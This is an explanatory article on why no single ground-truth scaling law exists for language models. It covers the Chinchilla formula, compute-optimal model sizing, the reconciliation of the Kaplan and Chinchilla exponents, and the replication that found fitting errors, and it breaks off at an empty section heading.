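# Why There Is No Single Ground-Truth Scaling Law for AI Models

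## What is a scaling law, and what would a true one be?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well an AI model will perform from the size of the model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Researchers get one by training a range of small models, measuring how well each performs, and fitting a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to larger models that cost too much to train more than once. Most of this work concerns language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Developers use the laws to decide how large the next model should be and how much text to train it on.

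*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) brought the method into general use by showing that a language model's error falls along smooth curves, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) fitted a different law, usually named after Chinchilla, the model trained to test it. The two studies recommended quite different model sizes, and many more laws have followed. Papers seldom argue openly about which law is true. They disagree mostly through their choice of "ground truth", the law or measurements against which they check their results. Building a law from its parts helps show what that phrase could mean.

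### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its loss is its average error on held-out text, which is text it was not trained on, so a lower loss is better. The error on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it is measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, about 13.5 percent, for the right token.

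Three quantities describe the scale of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. D is the number of tokens in the training text. C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Once N and D are known, C follows almost exactly:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues get the six by counting operations per parameter. When a model with N parameters processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations, another 4N. The total is about 6N per token, so training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

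The 6ND shortcut is good but not perfect. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, points out that the shortcut may fail for models that read very long passages at once, because it leaves out computation that grows with the length of the passage.

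### The formula, term by term

The law that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed has three terms that add up to the loss L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) call this form "arguably the most popular" one for scaling laws. N and D describe the run, and researchers fit the other five symbols to their measurements. Hoffmann and colleagues got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

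"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" justifies the three terms by comparing three predictors. The first knows the exact probability of every next token. It still has some loss, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next, and this irreducible loss is E. The second is the best possible transformer (the standard network design for language models) with N parameters. It does worse than the first because it is finite, and A/N^α is the added loss. The third is the model that a real training run produces. It does worse again because it has seen only D tokens, once each, and has made a limited number of updates. B/D^β is the loss this adds.

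The exponents α and β set how fast the two gaps close. With the values above, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 21 percent, and doubling the tokens cuts the third by 18 percent. The coefficients A and B set how large each gap is to begin with. They are hard to interpret on their own because A, for example, is the size of the second term for an imaginary model with a single parameter. Kaplan and colleagues note that the corresponding constants in their own formula depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, and so have no fundamental meaning.

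Applying the formula to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, shows what each term contributes. Gopher was earlier and larger, but both models used about the same compute.

| Model | N | D | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss a little, but its additional training text lowers it by more. In both rows, most of the predicted loss is E, which no one can measure directly because that would take an infinitely large model and endless text. E is estimated in the fit along with the other four numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that an error in E can distort the exponents. If E is too high, the loss above it seems to shrink faster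 than it does, and the fitted exponents are too large.

Theory does not determine the exponents either. Hoffmann and colleagues cite results for simpler networks and for the training algorithm that would suggest exponents of about one half, but their fit gave clearly lower values. The argument from three predictors therefore makes the shape of the formula plausible, but all five numbers in it were fitted to the training runs.

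### The best way to spend a budget

A developer usually knows roughly how much compute is available and has to divide it between a larger model and more text. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss, and it follows from the formula with a little calculus.

Since C = 6ND, fixing C means that D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

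As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The minimum lies where the two changes cancel, which is where the derivative is zero:

αA·N^(−α−1) = βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1)

Collecting the powers of N on one side gives N^(α+β) = (αA/(βB))·(C/6)^β, and therefore

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

The best number of tokens is whatever the budget then allows, D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)).

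E has dropped out, so the irreducible loss doesn't directly affect the best split, though it does affect the fitted exponents. How fast the optimal model size grows with compute depends only on α and β. If they were equal, parameters and tokens would both grow as the square root of compute, and tokens per parameter would stay the same at every scale. If α is larger, as in the fit above, tokens should grow somewhat faster than parameters. A and B enter only through G, which shifts the whole line up or down.

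The result is sensitive to rounding. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, the five values as printed give an optimal size of about 32 billion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues report 40 billion from the same fit. The gap comes from rounding the exponents to two decimals.

### Three ways to estimate it

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split using three methods. Later papers refer to these methods by number.

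Approach 1 uses learning curves, which plot a model's loss against the compute it has used so far. The team took models from 70 million to 10 billion parameters and trained each size four times, with training lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. In every run they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, tenfold on a schedule matched to the planned length. They smoothed the curves and filled in the gaps between measurements to get a loss at every level of compute each run passed through. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted the model's size and how many tokens it had trained on by then. Those lowest points form the compute-efficient frontier. Fitting a power law to the model sizes along it gave N_opt ∝ C^0.50.

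Approach 2 uses only finished runs. The team fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and trained models of many sizes at each one, choosing the number of tokens so that every run used exactly its budget. For each budget, plotting final loss against model size gives a valley-shaped isoFLOP curve, because small models lack capacity and large ones use up the budget before training on enough tokens. The team fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point, then fitted a power law to the nine lowest points, which gave N_opt ∝ C^0.49. This method assumes only that a parabola describes each valley well near the bottom, so it doesn't depend on the three-term formula.

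Approach 3 fits the formula to the final losses of all these runs, and the best split then follows from the derivation above. For each run, it takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses and converts it into a penalty, the Huber loss. The penalty grows with the square of the difference up to a threshold of 0.001, roughly a tenth of a percent of the loss, and only in proportion to the difference beyond that, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a larger threshold made the fit follow the small runs too closely and predict larger runs poorly.

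An algorithm called L-BFGS then searches for the five values with the lowest total penalty. It starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the values to reduce the penalty, using the slope and an estimate of the curvature. The penalty has several local minima, and the search stops at the first one it reaches, which may not be the lowest. The team therefore ran it from every point of a grid: five starting values each for α, β and the logarithm of E, and six each for the logarithms of A and B, for a total of 4,500 starts. They kept the fit with the lowest penalty, which gave N_opt ∝ C^0.46.

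Hoffmann and colleagues read their exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 as broad agreement, and the three were close compared with the 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues. But small differences in an exponent lead to large differences in predictions when extrapolated far enough. For a model with a trillion parameters, the recommended amount of training data is about 21 trillion tokens under Approach 1 and about 94 trillion under Approach 3. Approach 3 has since become the standard procedure, according to Mlodozeniec and Frei, even though *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Besiroglu and colleagues, could not reproduce its published result.

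### Why laws are expensive

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Spend Less, Fit Better* that fitting a scaling law "can itself cost millions". That money goes into the training runs, since the fitting step costs next to nothing. In one of their benchmarks, a refit took about a second.

Fitting a scaling law takes a lot of compute, partly because each point on the curve should show what a model of that size can do when trained well. The best learning rate and batch size (the amount of text per update) change with scale, so each pair of N and D may need its own set of trial runs. Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, list the compute used in several open studies. An English-language grid from the OpenEuroLLM project comprises 909 runs and 1.45 × 10^23 FLOPs. That is a quarter of the compute used to train Gopher, though the largest model in the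 study has only 1.7 billion parameters. The fit uses only the lowest loss at each scale, so it leaves out most of those runs.

Fitting a scaling law can also be a recurring cost. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) fitted laws to many model families. A family is a set of models that share one training recipe and differ only in size and amount of training data. They often found dramatic differences between families in all five fitted values, so a new architecture or a new mix of text may need a new law. Few groups can pay for that repeatedly, and researchers reuse the same public data. For example, *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) tests its formulas on five published grids of language-model runs, including Chinchilla's. In the survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, most of the papers that reported how many data points they fitted had used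 fewer than 50.

This is why researchers are interested in cheaper methods. Jha and colleagues let an algorithm choose the runs, working up from small budgets to large ones, and report 10- to 100-fold savings. Li, Li and colleagues choose each new run by how much it should reduce uncertainty at the target scale relative to its cost, and often come close to the full result with about a tenth of the training budget. In *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) stop unpromising models early and save up to 98.7 percent. All of these figures depend on there being a correct answer that the cheaper method nearly matches.

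### What "ground truth" could mean

The most demanding candidate is the average loss that a fixed recipe would give at every scale. It has to be an average because the initial parameters are random, which Choshen and colleagues found can change the loss by up to 4 percent. Li, Li and colleagues write this as y = f(x; θ*) + ε, where x describes the run, f is the chosen formula, ε is random noise and θ* is the "unknown ground-truth parameter". This equation assumes that a fixed recipe has an average loss at each scale, which is hard to doubt, and that these averages lie exactly on a curve of the form f, which is a much stronger claim. If the second assumption is false, there is no true α or β to find, only values that approximate the averages well over some range. Either way, no one can observe the averages at every scale. Researchers know θ* only in simulations, where they have picked it themselves.

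Papers mostly use the law fitted to every run they have instead. Jha and colleagues take a finished grid, fit the formula to all the runs below a compute limit, and measure how far an estimate made with less compute falls from those "ground truth" parameters. Li, Li and colleagues report a similar benchmark under the name "All Data". This reference can be computed, but it is also an estimate, with its own noise and fitting choices. A method that matches it using less compute has been shown only to reproduce the fuller fit, including its mistakes. Jha and colleagues compute two such references, one from the runs below the limit and one from the entire grid. They also concede that some of their measures lose their meaning without a reference fit, which anyone trying to save money on a new law would not have.

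The remaining candidate is the measured loss of particular large runs, which the researcher leaves out of the fit and uses to check the prediction. The Delphi suite, a set of 88 runs with one recipe, has this design. Its 81 small runs use between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. The seven held-out runs go up to 10^23, more than 300 times the largest budget in the fit. *Meta Models* (2026) reports average errors on those seven runs of 0.149 nats for the three-term formula, 0.018 for the Delphi team's own earlier forecast, and 0.009 for a machine-learning model that corrects the formula's errors.

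A measured loss is a fact in a way that a fitted exponent is not. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore considers a law useful if it predicts held-out runs at the scale where people will make decisions. But few losses have been measured at such scales. Delphi has three runs each at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs and only one at 10^23, so chance variation at the largest scale is unmeasured. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and no tests in between. Even a good prediction at one scale doesn't identify a single law, because, as Jha and colleagues note, different fits can have similar errors on the held-out runs and still give very different predictions at much larger budgets.

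The same low-compute method can score well against one of these candidates and poorly against another. It might match the full fit closely but miss the large runs because the full fit misses them too, or it might predict the large runs well with exponents that differ from the reference. Schram and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted to score their own method. They write that scaling laws come from experiments and depend on many factors, and that there is no "one gold-standard ground truth" value. They settled on two reference laws.

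Most of the factors are decisions that researchers make. Kaplan and Hoffmann chose different ways to count parameters and lower the learning rate. Researchers also choose the fitting procedure, the formula, which model sizes and training lengths to include, and the text and model family, on which everything else depends. Anyone who proposes a method that uses less compute must also decide what to test it against, and anyone who publishes a law must decide how much of its uncertainty to report.

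## Why did the two best-known studies recommend different model sizes?

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the recommended model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73. A developer with a thousand times more compute would therefore train a model about 155 times larger on only 6.5 times as much text. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.50 from Hoffmann and colleagues, model size and training text would both grow by a factor of about 32.

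Kaplan's team concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", and for two years developers acted on this by making models larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

At modest compute budgets, the two laws give fairly similar model sizes. For 10^21 FLOPs, the best size is 4.68 billion parameters under the Kaplan law and 2.86 billion under the Chinchilla law. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss. Extended to Gopher's budget, which is 576 times larger, the Kaplan law gives about 480 billion parameters and the Chinchilla law 69 billion. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, then beat Gopher on nearly every task the team tried. So the Kaplan law was wrong about large models, but no one showed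 in detail why Kaplan's runs had led to that result until two years later.

### How the two studies were set up

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, many below 100 million | over 400 models, 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, most above 500 million |
| Text | WebText2: 23 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit | MassiveText: web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia |
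| Learning rate | rises for 3,000 steps, then falls to zero on a schedule of 250,000 steps | falls tenfold on a schedule matched to the length of each run |
| Parameters counted | all except embeddings | all |

Kaplan's schedule covered 131 billion tokens, in about 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each. To find the best model size for each smaller compute budget, the team compared the models' losses partway through training instead of training separate models for that budget.

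Hoffmann and colleagues argued that measuring loss partway through a long training schedule contributed to Kaplan's preference for larger models over more text. The learning rate is still high at that point, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop there, and short training looks worse than it is. They showed that a schedule more than 25 percent too long noticeably raises the final loss. But a higher loss does not by itself change the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. If the penalty is similar for all model sizes, the same size still gives the lowest loss at each compute budget.

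### Leaving out the embeddings

A language model's embedding matrix holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, which the model looks up when it reads that token. Kaplan and colleagues left this matrix out of the parameter count, N, because models with different numbers of layers followed different curves when it was included. Without it, nearly all of the models fell on one curve.

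Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out what this choice does to the exponent. The size of the embedding matrix is the vocabulary size times the width of the model, meaning the length of the list of numbers for each token. The rest of the network grows with the number of layers times the width squared. If depth and width grow together, that is proportional to the width cubed, so the embeddings grow only as the cube root of everything else. Writing N′ for the parameters without embeddings, they get

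N = N′ + ω·N′^(1/3)

They fitted this form to the model sizes in the Chinchilla study and found ω ≈ 47,491. The embeddings therefore dominate small models and hardly matter in large ones:

| Parameters without embeddings | Embedding parameters | Embeddings as share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 10.2 million | 51% |
| 100 million | 22 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 4.5% |
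| 70 billion | 196 million | 0.3% |

Next they put this expression for N into the three-term Chinchilla formula. They also replaced C with C′ = 6N′D, the compute as Kaplan counted it:

L = E + A/(N′ + ω·N′^(1/3))^α + B·(6N′/C′)^β

Setting the derivative to zero, as before, gives the best N′ for each C′. The result is no longer a power law. On logarithmic axes it is a curve whose slope, the local exponent, depends on model size. With the constants they used, the slope is about 0.76 for the tiniest models, rises to almost 1 at around two million parameters, and then falls towards 0.51. The slope is steeper for small models because embeddings make up most of their parameters but grow slowly. For the total to keep pace with compute, the remaining parameters have to grow much faster than the total.

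A straight line fitted to part of this curve has the curve's average slope over that part. To find the slope Kaplan would have found, Pearce and Song simulated learning curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, not counting embeddings. They then fitted a power law to the compute-efficient frontier, as in Approach 1. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's five published values, which came from a faulty fit, and 0.78 with the corrected values from *Chinchilla Scaling*. Both are close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the law used to simulate the data has an exponent near 0.5.

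The same changes also explain most of a second discrepancy, in how quickly loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls as C^−0.057, while in the Chinchilla formula the loss above E falls as C^−0.155 or C^−0.178, depending on the set of values used. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's formula, which has no E, to their simulated data, they got exponents of −0.066 and −0.069.

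The simulation assumes that the Chinchilla formula is true and holds for models tens of thousands of times smaller than any that Hoffmann trained. It shows that we should expect Kaplan's exponent if the Chinchilla law is right, but not that the law is right. As a check, Pearce and Song trained five real models with between 0.8 and 4.6 million parameters. These were toy models that processed only 16 tokens at a time, but the same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when Pearce and Song counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

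Later studies also found that the exponent depends on how parameters are counted. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that, for two-layer transformers, parameters and tokens grew nearly equally when the count included embeddings, but the size exponent was 0.742 when it did not. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studies networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses. One set of runs gave exponents of 0.75, 0.62 and 0.56 under three counting rules. All three fits had an R² of about 0.996, so the quality of the fit gave no reason to prefer any of the rules.

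### The last layer, the warm-up and the tuning

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, studied the same discrepancy independently and mostly by experiment. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed one feature of the set-up after another. They analysed over 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They trained on OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan's text, and RefinedWeb, which resembles the web pages in Hoffmann's training data. They used an isoFLOP curve to find the best model size at each of up to 12 compute budgets, and then fitted a power law to those sizes.

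| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warm-up also shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The exponents in the top row are well above 0.73 because Kaplan's published figure already includes a correction. The batch of 524,000 tokens was wastefully large for small models, and Kaplan and colleagues knew it. They estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a very small batch:

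C_min = C/(1 + B/B_crit)

Here B is the batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring little benefit. B_crit rises as the loss falls. By their fit, a run at a loss of 4 nats counts for about a third of its actual compute, and a run at 3 nats for about two thirds. The correction therefore shrinks small budgets more than large ones, which makes the line flatter. Without the correction, Kaplan's exponent was 0.88, the number Porian and colleagues set out to reproduce.

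Kaplan's team left out the compute used by a model's last layer, which multiplies the model's internal state by a large matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. They may have done so because their models used the same matrix for the embeddings, whose compute they also left out. Looking up an embedding takes almost no compute, but the multiplication in the last layer takes much more. In the smallest model of Porian and colleagues, Kaplan's rule includes only 0.33 million of the 5.17 million parameters and so leaves out over 90 percent of the compute, compared with about 8 percent in their largest model. Counting the last layer lowered the exponent by 0.13 on RefinedWeb and 0.17 on OpenWebText2.

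Training usually starts with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from a tiny value. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. For small models, that was about as long as the best run for their compute budget, or longer, so they had to train on extra text just to get past it. Beyond that point, the best amount of text grew slowly with compute, and nearly all the extra compute went into model size. When Porian and colleagues set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters, the exponent for model size fell to 0.60.

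Hoffmann attributed the difference to learning-rate decay, so Porian and colleagues tested that explanation separately. At the budgets in their experiments, the best runs used at most 10 billion tokens of Kaplan's 131-billion-token schedule, and the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5 percent. Kaplan's models had effectively trained without decay. Giving every run its own full decay lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. When Porian and colleagues removed decay altogether in the final set-up, they still got about 0.50. Decay does lower the loss, and lowers it more at larger budgets, but it has little influence on which model size is best.

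Part of the disagreement came from tuning. With Kaplan's batch size, the best small models train for only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. The team ran 642 trials on models of up to 221 million parameters, varying the learning rate, the batch size and β₂, which controls how much the optimizer smooths its estimate of the size of recent gradients. They fitted trends to the best values and used these to choose settings for every model. The batch size grew from 20 sequences for the smallest model to 640 for the largest. With these settings, the exponent was 0.497 on RefinedWeb, with a 95 percent interval of 0.49 to 0.50. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed between 14 and 16, whereas it had ranged from 8 to 1,536 in the imitation of Kaplan's set-up. Extended to Chinchilla's budget, the fit gives a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's.

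Porian and colleagues checked whether their tuning had favoured this outcome. Every trial trained for 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla law gives, so the chosen settings might suit that ratio best. The team used the losses recorded during the trials to estimate the results of perfect tuning at every ratio. The exponent moved by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's value. The estimate covers only the smaller budgets, but tuning matters most there.

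### Do the two explanations conflict?

Pearce and Song mostly agree with Porian and colleagues. The embeddings in the first paper and the last layer in the second have the same number of parameters, the vocabulary size times the width. Both teams found that leaving them out was the largest single cause of the different recommendations. Pearce and Song also compared learning-rate schedules on their small models and found, like Porian's team, that decay matters little. The exponent was 0.49 both without decay and with six separately planned runs per model. Using one learning rate for all sizes instead of the best one for each raised the exponent to 0.58, which supports the finding about tuning.

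The two analyses differ on how much of the gap the incomplete count explains. In Pearce and Song's simulation, it accounts for slightly more than the whole gap. In the RefinedWeb experiments by Porian and colleagues, it accounts for less than half, and warm-up and tuning account for roughly equal shares of the rest. Much of this difference comes from the starting points. Pearce and Song were explaining an exponent of 0.73, which Kaplan had already corrected for much of the batch-size problem, while Porian and colleagues were explaining 0.88. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the long warm-up and the incomplete count, they got 0.717, very close to Kaplan's corrected figure.

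The simulation does not include the warm-up. If leaving out the embeddings was enough to produce 0.73, a warm-up that adds another 0.1 should have pushed Kaplan's exponent above 0.73. The range of model sizes probably matters, because the simulated models start at 790 parameters and Porian's at 330,000 by the same count, and the embedding effect varies a great deal between those sizes. Exactly how much each factor contributed to Kaplan's result is uncertain, and finding out would require reanalyzing the original runs.

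All these causes affect small models most. As models grow, the last layer becomes a negligible part of the total, a fixed warm-up becomes short compared with the run, and the loss depends less on exact tuning. Hoffmann and colleagues were therefore partly right, since they had also named their larger models as an important difference. If Kaplan's team had trained much larger models in the same way, their exponent would probably have moved towards 0.5.

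### How much miscounting can the Chinchilla law withstand?

A counting rule had misled one study, and the other study's counts have unexplained discrepancies. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the sizes of 50 Chinchilla models from their published dimensions. None matched the published size, and the differences averaged 7.4 percent and reached 15.2 percent. Changing a 4 to a 5 in the formula's term for the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, reproduced 44 of the 50 published values. It isn't clear why Hoffmann's team would have counted that way.

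The discrepancy had little effect on the results. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the three-term formula with the published sizes, the recalculated sizes and the sizes from the altered formula. None of the five fitted values changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio was slightly steadier with the recalculated sizes, falling by 0.6 instead of 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute.

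They then distorted the sizes on purpose, in four ways, to see what it would take to change the result.

| Change to the parameter counts | Range | Effect on α | Effect on the best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by a constant | 0.001 to 1,000 | almost none | different level, still flat as compute grows |
| Add a constant to all | −40 million to +40 million | from 0.199 to 0.481 | falls with compute when the constant is negative, rises when it is positive |
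| Stretch or compress the range, by raising sizes to a power s | s from 0.32 to 3.2 | about 0.35/s | falls with compute when s is above 1, rises when it is below |
| Random error for each model | from slight to very large | falls slightly, becomes very uncertain | higher level, interval about ten times wider |

Doubling every N doesn't change α, because a larger A offsets it. Adding a constant to every N does change α, because it alters small models by a much larger percentage than large ones, and no choice of A can offset that. The exponent for the best model size is β/(α+β). With β at its corrected value of about 0.37, the range of α for added constants gives exponents from about 0.65 down to 0.43. Stretching and compressing the range of model sizes gives exponents from about 0.77 to 0.25. A large enough error of this kind could therefore turn the Chinchilla result into something like Kaplan's.

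The most extreme of these changes are far larger than any plausible mistake. Subtracting 40 million parameters leaves the smallest model, which has 42 million, with only 2 million. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the Chinchilla result is a "durable guide" for developers, and their evidence supports this well for errors in the parameter counts. But all their fits use the same losses from the same training runs, so changing the recorded sizes cannot show what would have happened with other text, another architecture or a different optimizer. The changes that did tilt the result also include the kind that misled Kaplan's team, who left out the embeddings and so removed a larger share of the parameters from small models than from large ones.

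### A disagreement traced to its causes

Much of the gap between Kaplan and Chinchilla came from specific choices that researchers could reverse to measure their effects. The evidence clearly favours Chinchilla's advice for large transformers, and later work often treats its law as settled. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the method of Pearce and Song to convert older laws to total parameters before using them. In an appendix, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) takes the Chinchilla formula "as ground-truth" to calculate how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan.

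Explaining why the two studies disagreed does not establish a law that holds for every training recipe. Porian and colleagues judged their corrections by how close they came to the Chinchilla exponent, and they also had to choose how to count parameters. When they included attention's compute in the count, the results were much the same over the range they had tested, but the predicted best size at Chinchilla's budget rose by about 16 billion parameters. They could not say for certain which count is better, and noted only that the larger prediction is a bit worse "if we take the Hoffmann et al. scaling law as ground truth".

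Other careful studies have not all found an exponent of 0.50 either. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek also tuned its settings and used isoFLOP curves, but got 0.578 on OpenWebText2, where Porian and colleagues got 0.518. DeepSeek attributed its higher exponent to the quality of the text. Porian's team suspected that DeepSeek's models had seen some of the text more than once.

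## Can the same training runs yield different laws?

Kaplan and Hoffmann trained different models in different ways, which explains why their laws differed. But two teams can also get different laws from the same runs and the same formula. Fitting the formula means finding the five values that best match the measured losses. That search can stop too early or use a poor shortcut, and many sets of values may fit almost equally well. All three problems have occurred, and the best-known case is the Chinchilla law.

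### Refitting the Chinchilla runs

To check Approach 3, the direct fit of the three-term formula, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the losses from a chart in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Each run is a dot whose position shows its model size and compute and whose colour shows its loss. The team read the exact positions from the graphics file and matched the colours to the scale beside the chart. The scale has only 256 colours, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01. The team excluded five runs with unusually high losses, all trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and kept 240.

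They then repeated the fit with the same formula, the same penalty and the same grid of starting values:

| | Original fit, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for the best model size, β/(α+β) | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

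The clearest differences are in E and β. B is five times larger in the refit, but its standard error is too large for the change to be statistically significant.

The two laws predict almost the same loss for a medium-sized run. For example, both predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. In the refit, the irreducible loss, E, is 0.124 higher and the data term, B/D^β, is 0.122 lower, so the two changes nearly cancel. At larger scales they no longer cancel, because the data term shrinks as the number of training tokens grows, while E stays constant. For Chinchilla, the original values predict a loss of 1.92 and the refit predicts 1.97.

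The advice differs much more than the predicted losses. Putting each set of values into the formula for the compute-optimal split, with Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, gives:

| | Best model size | Best amount of text | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, unrounded | 40.3 billion parameters | 2.38 trillion tokens | 59 |
| Refit | 72.2 billion parameters | 1.33 trillion tokens | 18 |

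Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, which is inconsistent with their original fit but consistent with the refit. The refit also brings the exponent for model size close to the 0.50 and 0.49 of Approaches 1 and 2. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that Approach 3 favoured smaller models, and suggested this was because the penalty treated many low-compute runs as outliers and the compute-efficient frontier was slightly curved. That explanation was probably wrong, because the refit uses the same penalty and still removes most of the gap.

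### Two mistakes and an impossible interval

One fault was that the original paper rounded β to 0.28, while comments in its source file give 0.2849. The formula raises D, a very large number, to this power, so even a small rounding error changes the prediction noticeably. For a run on 100 billion tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term 13 percent too large, which adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. The fitting penalty starts to treat a run as an outlier when the prediction is off by a tenth of a percent, or about 0.002.

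The other fault was in the search. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, confirmed after the first version of the replication that his team had averaged the penalty over the runs instead of adding it up. Averaging doesn't change which values are best. But a search algorithm such as L-BFGS stops once further steps would bring too little improvement, and averaging over hundreds of runs makes every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the search stopped before it reached the minimum.

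Besiroglu and colleagues separated the effects of rounding and the early stop by computing a log-likelihood, which is higher when a law makes the observed losses more probable. It was 562 for the rounded values, 838 for the unrounded values and 880 for the refit. Rounding therefore accounts for most of the poor match to the data. The early stop accounts for the small remainder, which is still enough to change the model size between 40 billion and 72 billion parameters, so a law can look nearly right on a chart of the runs and still lead to a poor choice of size.

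The early stop also explains why Hoffmann's team reported so little uncertainty in their model-size exponent. They refitted the law 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the runs, and the middle 80 percent of the resulting exponents lay between 0.454 and 0.455. This interval doesn't contain 0.456, the exponent that the unrounded values give. Besiroglu's team estimated an interval about 0.05 wide, which is 50 times wider. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval of 0.001 would need 50² = 2,500 times as many runs as the 240 Besiroglu's team used, or about 600,000 (about half a million without rounding the width up to 0.05). Hoffmann's team had somewhat more than 400. Their repeated fits agreed so closely because each search had barely moved from its starting point.

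Borgeaud confirmed the cause, so the case doesn't rest on colours read from a chart. But the refit is also an estimate, and for budgets of 10^26 FLOPs or more, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Later work had meanwhile relied on the faulty values. In a summary of *Chinchilla Scaling*, the research group Epoch AI lists examples including a study of how large to make models that will serve many users, estimates of the carbon footprint of training, and several of its own analyses. This work required a formula that gives the loss for any combination of model size and amount of training text, which only Approach 3 provides.

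### Why the search is hard

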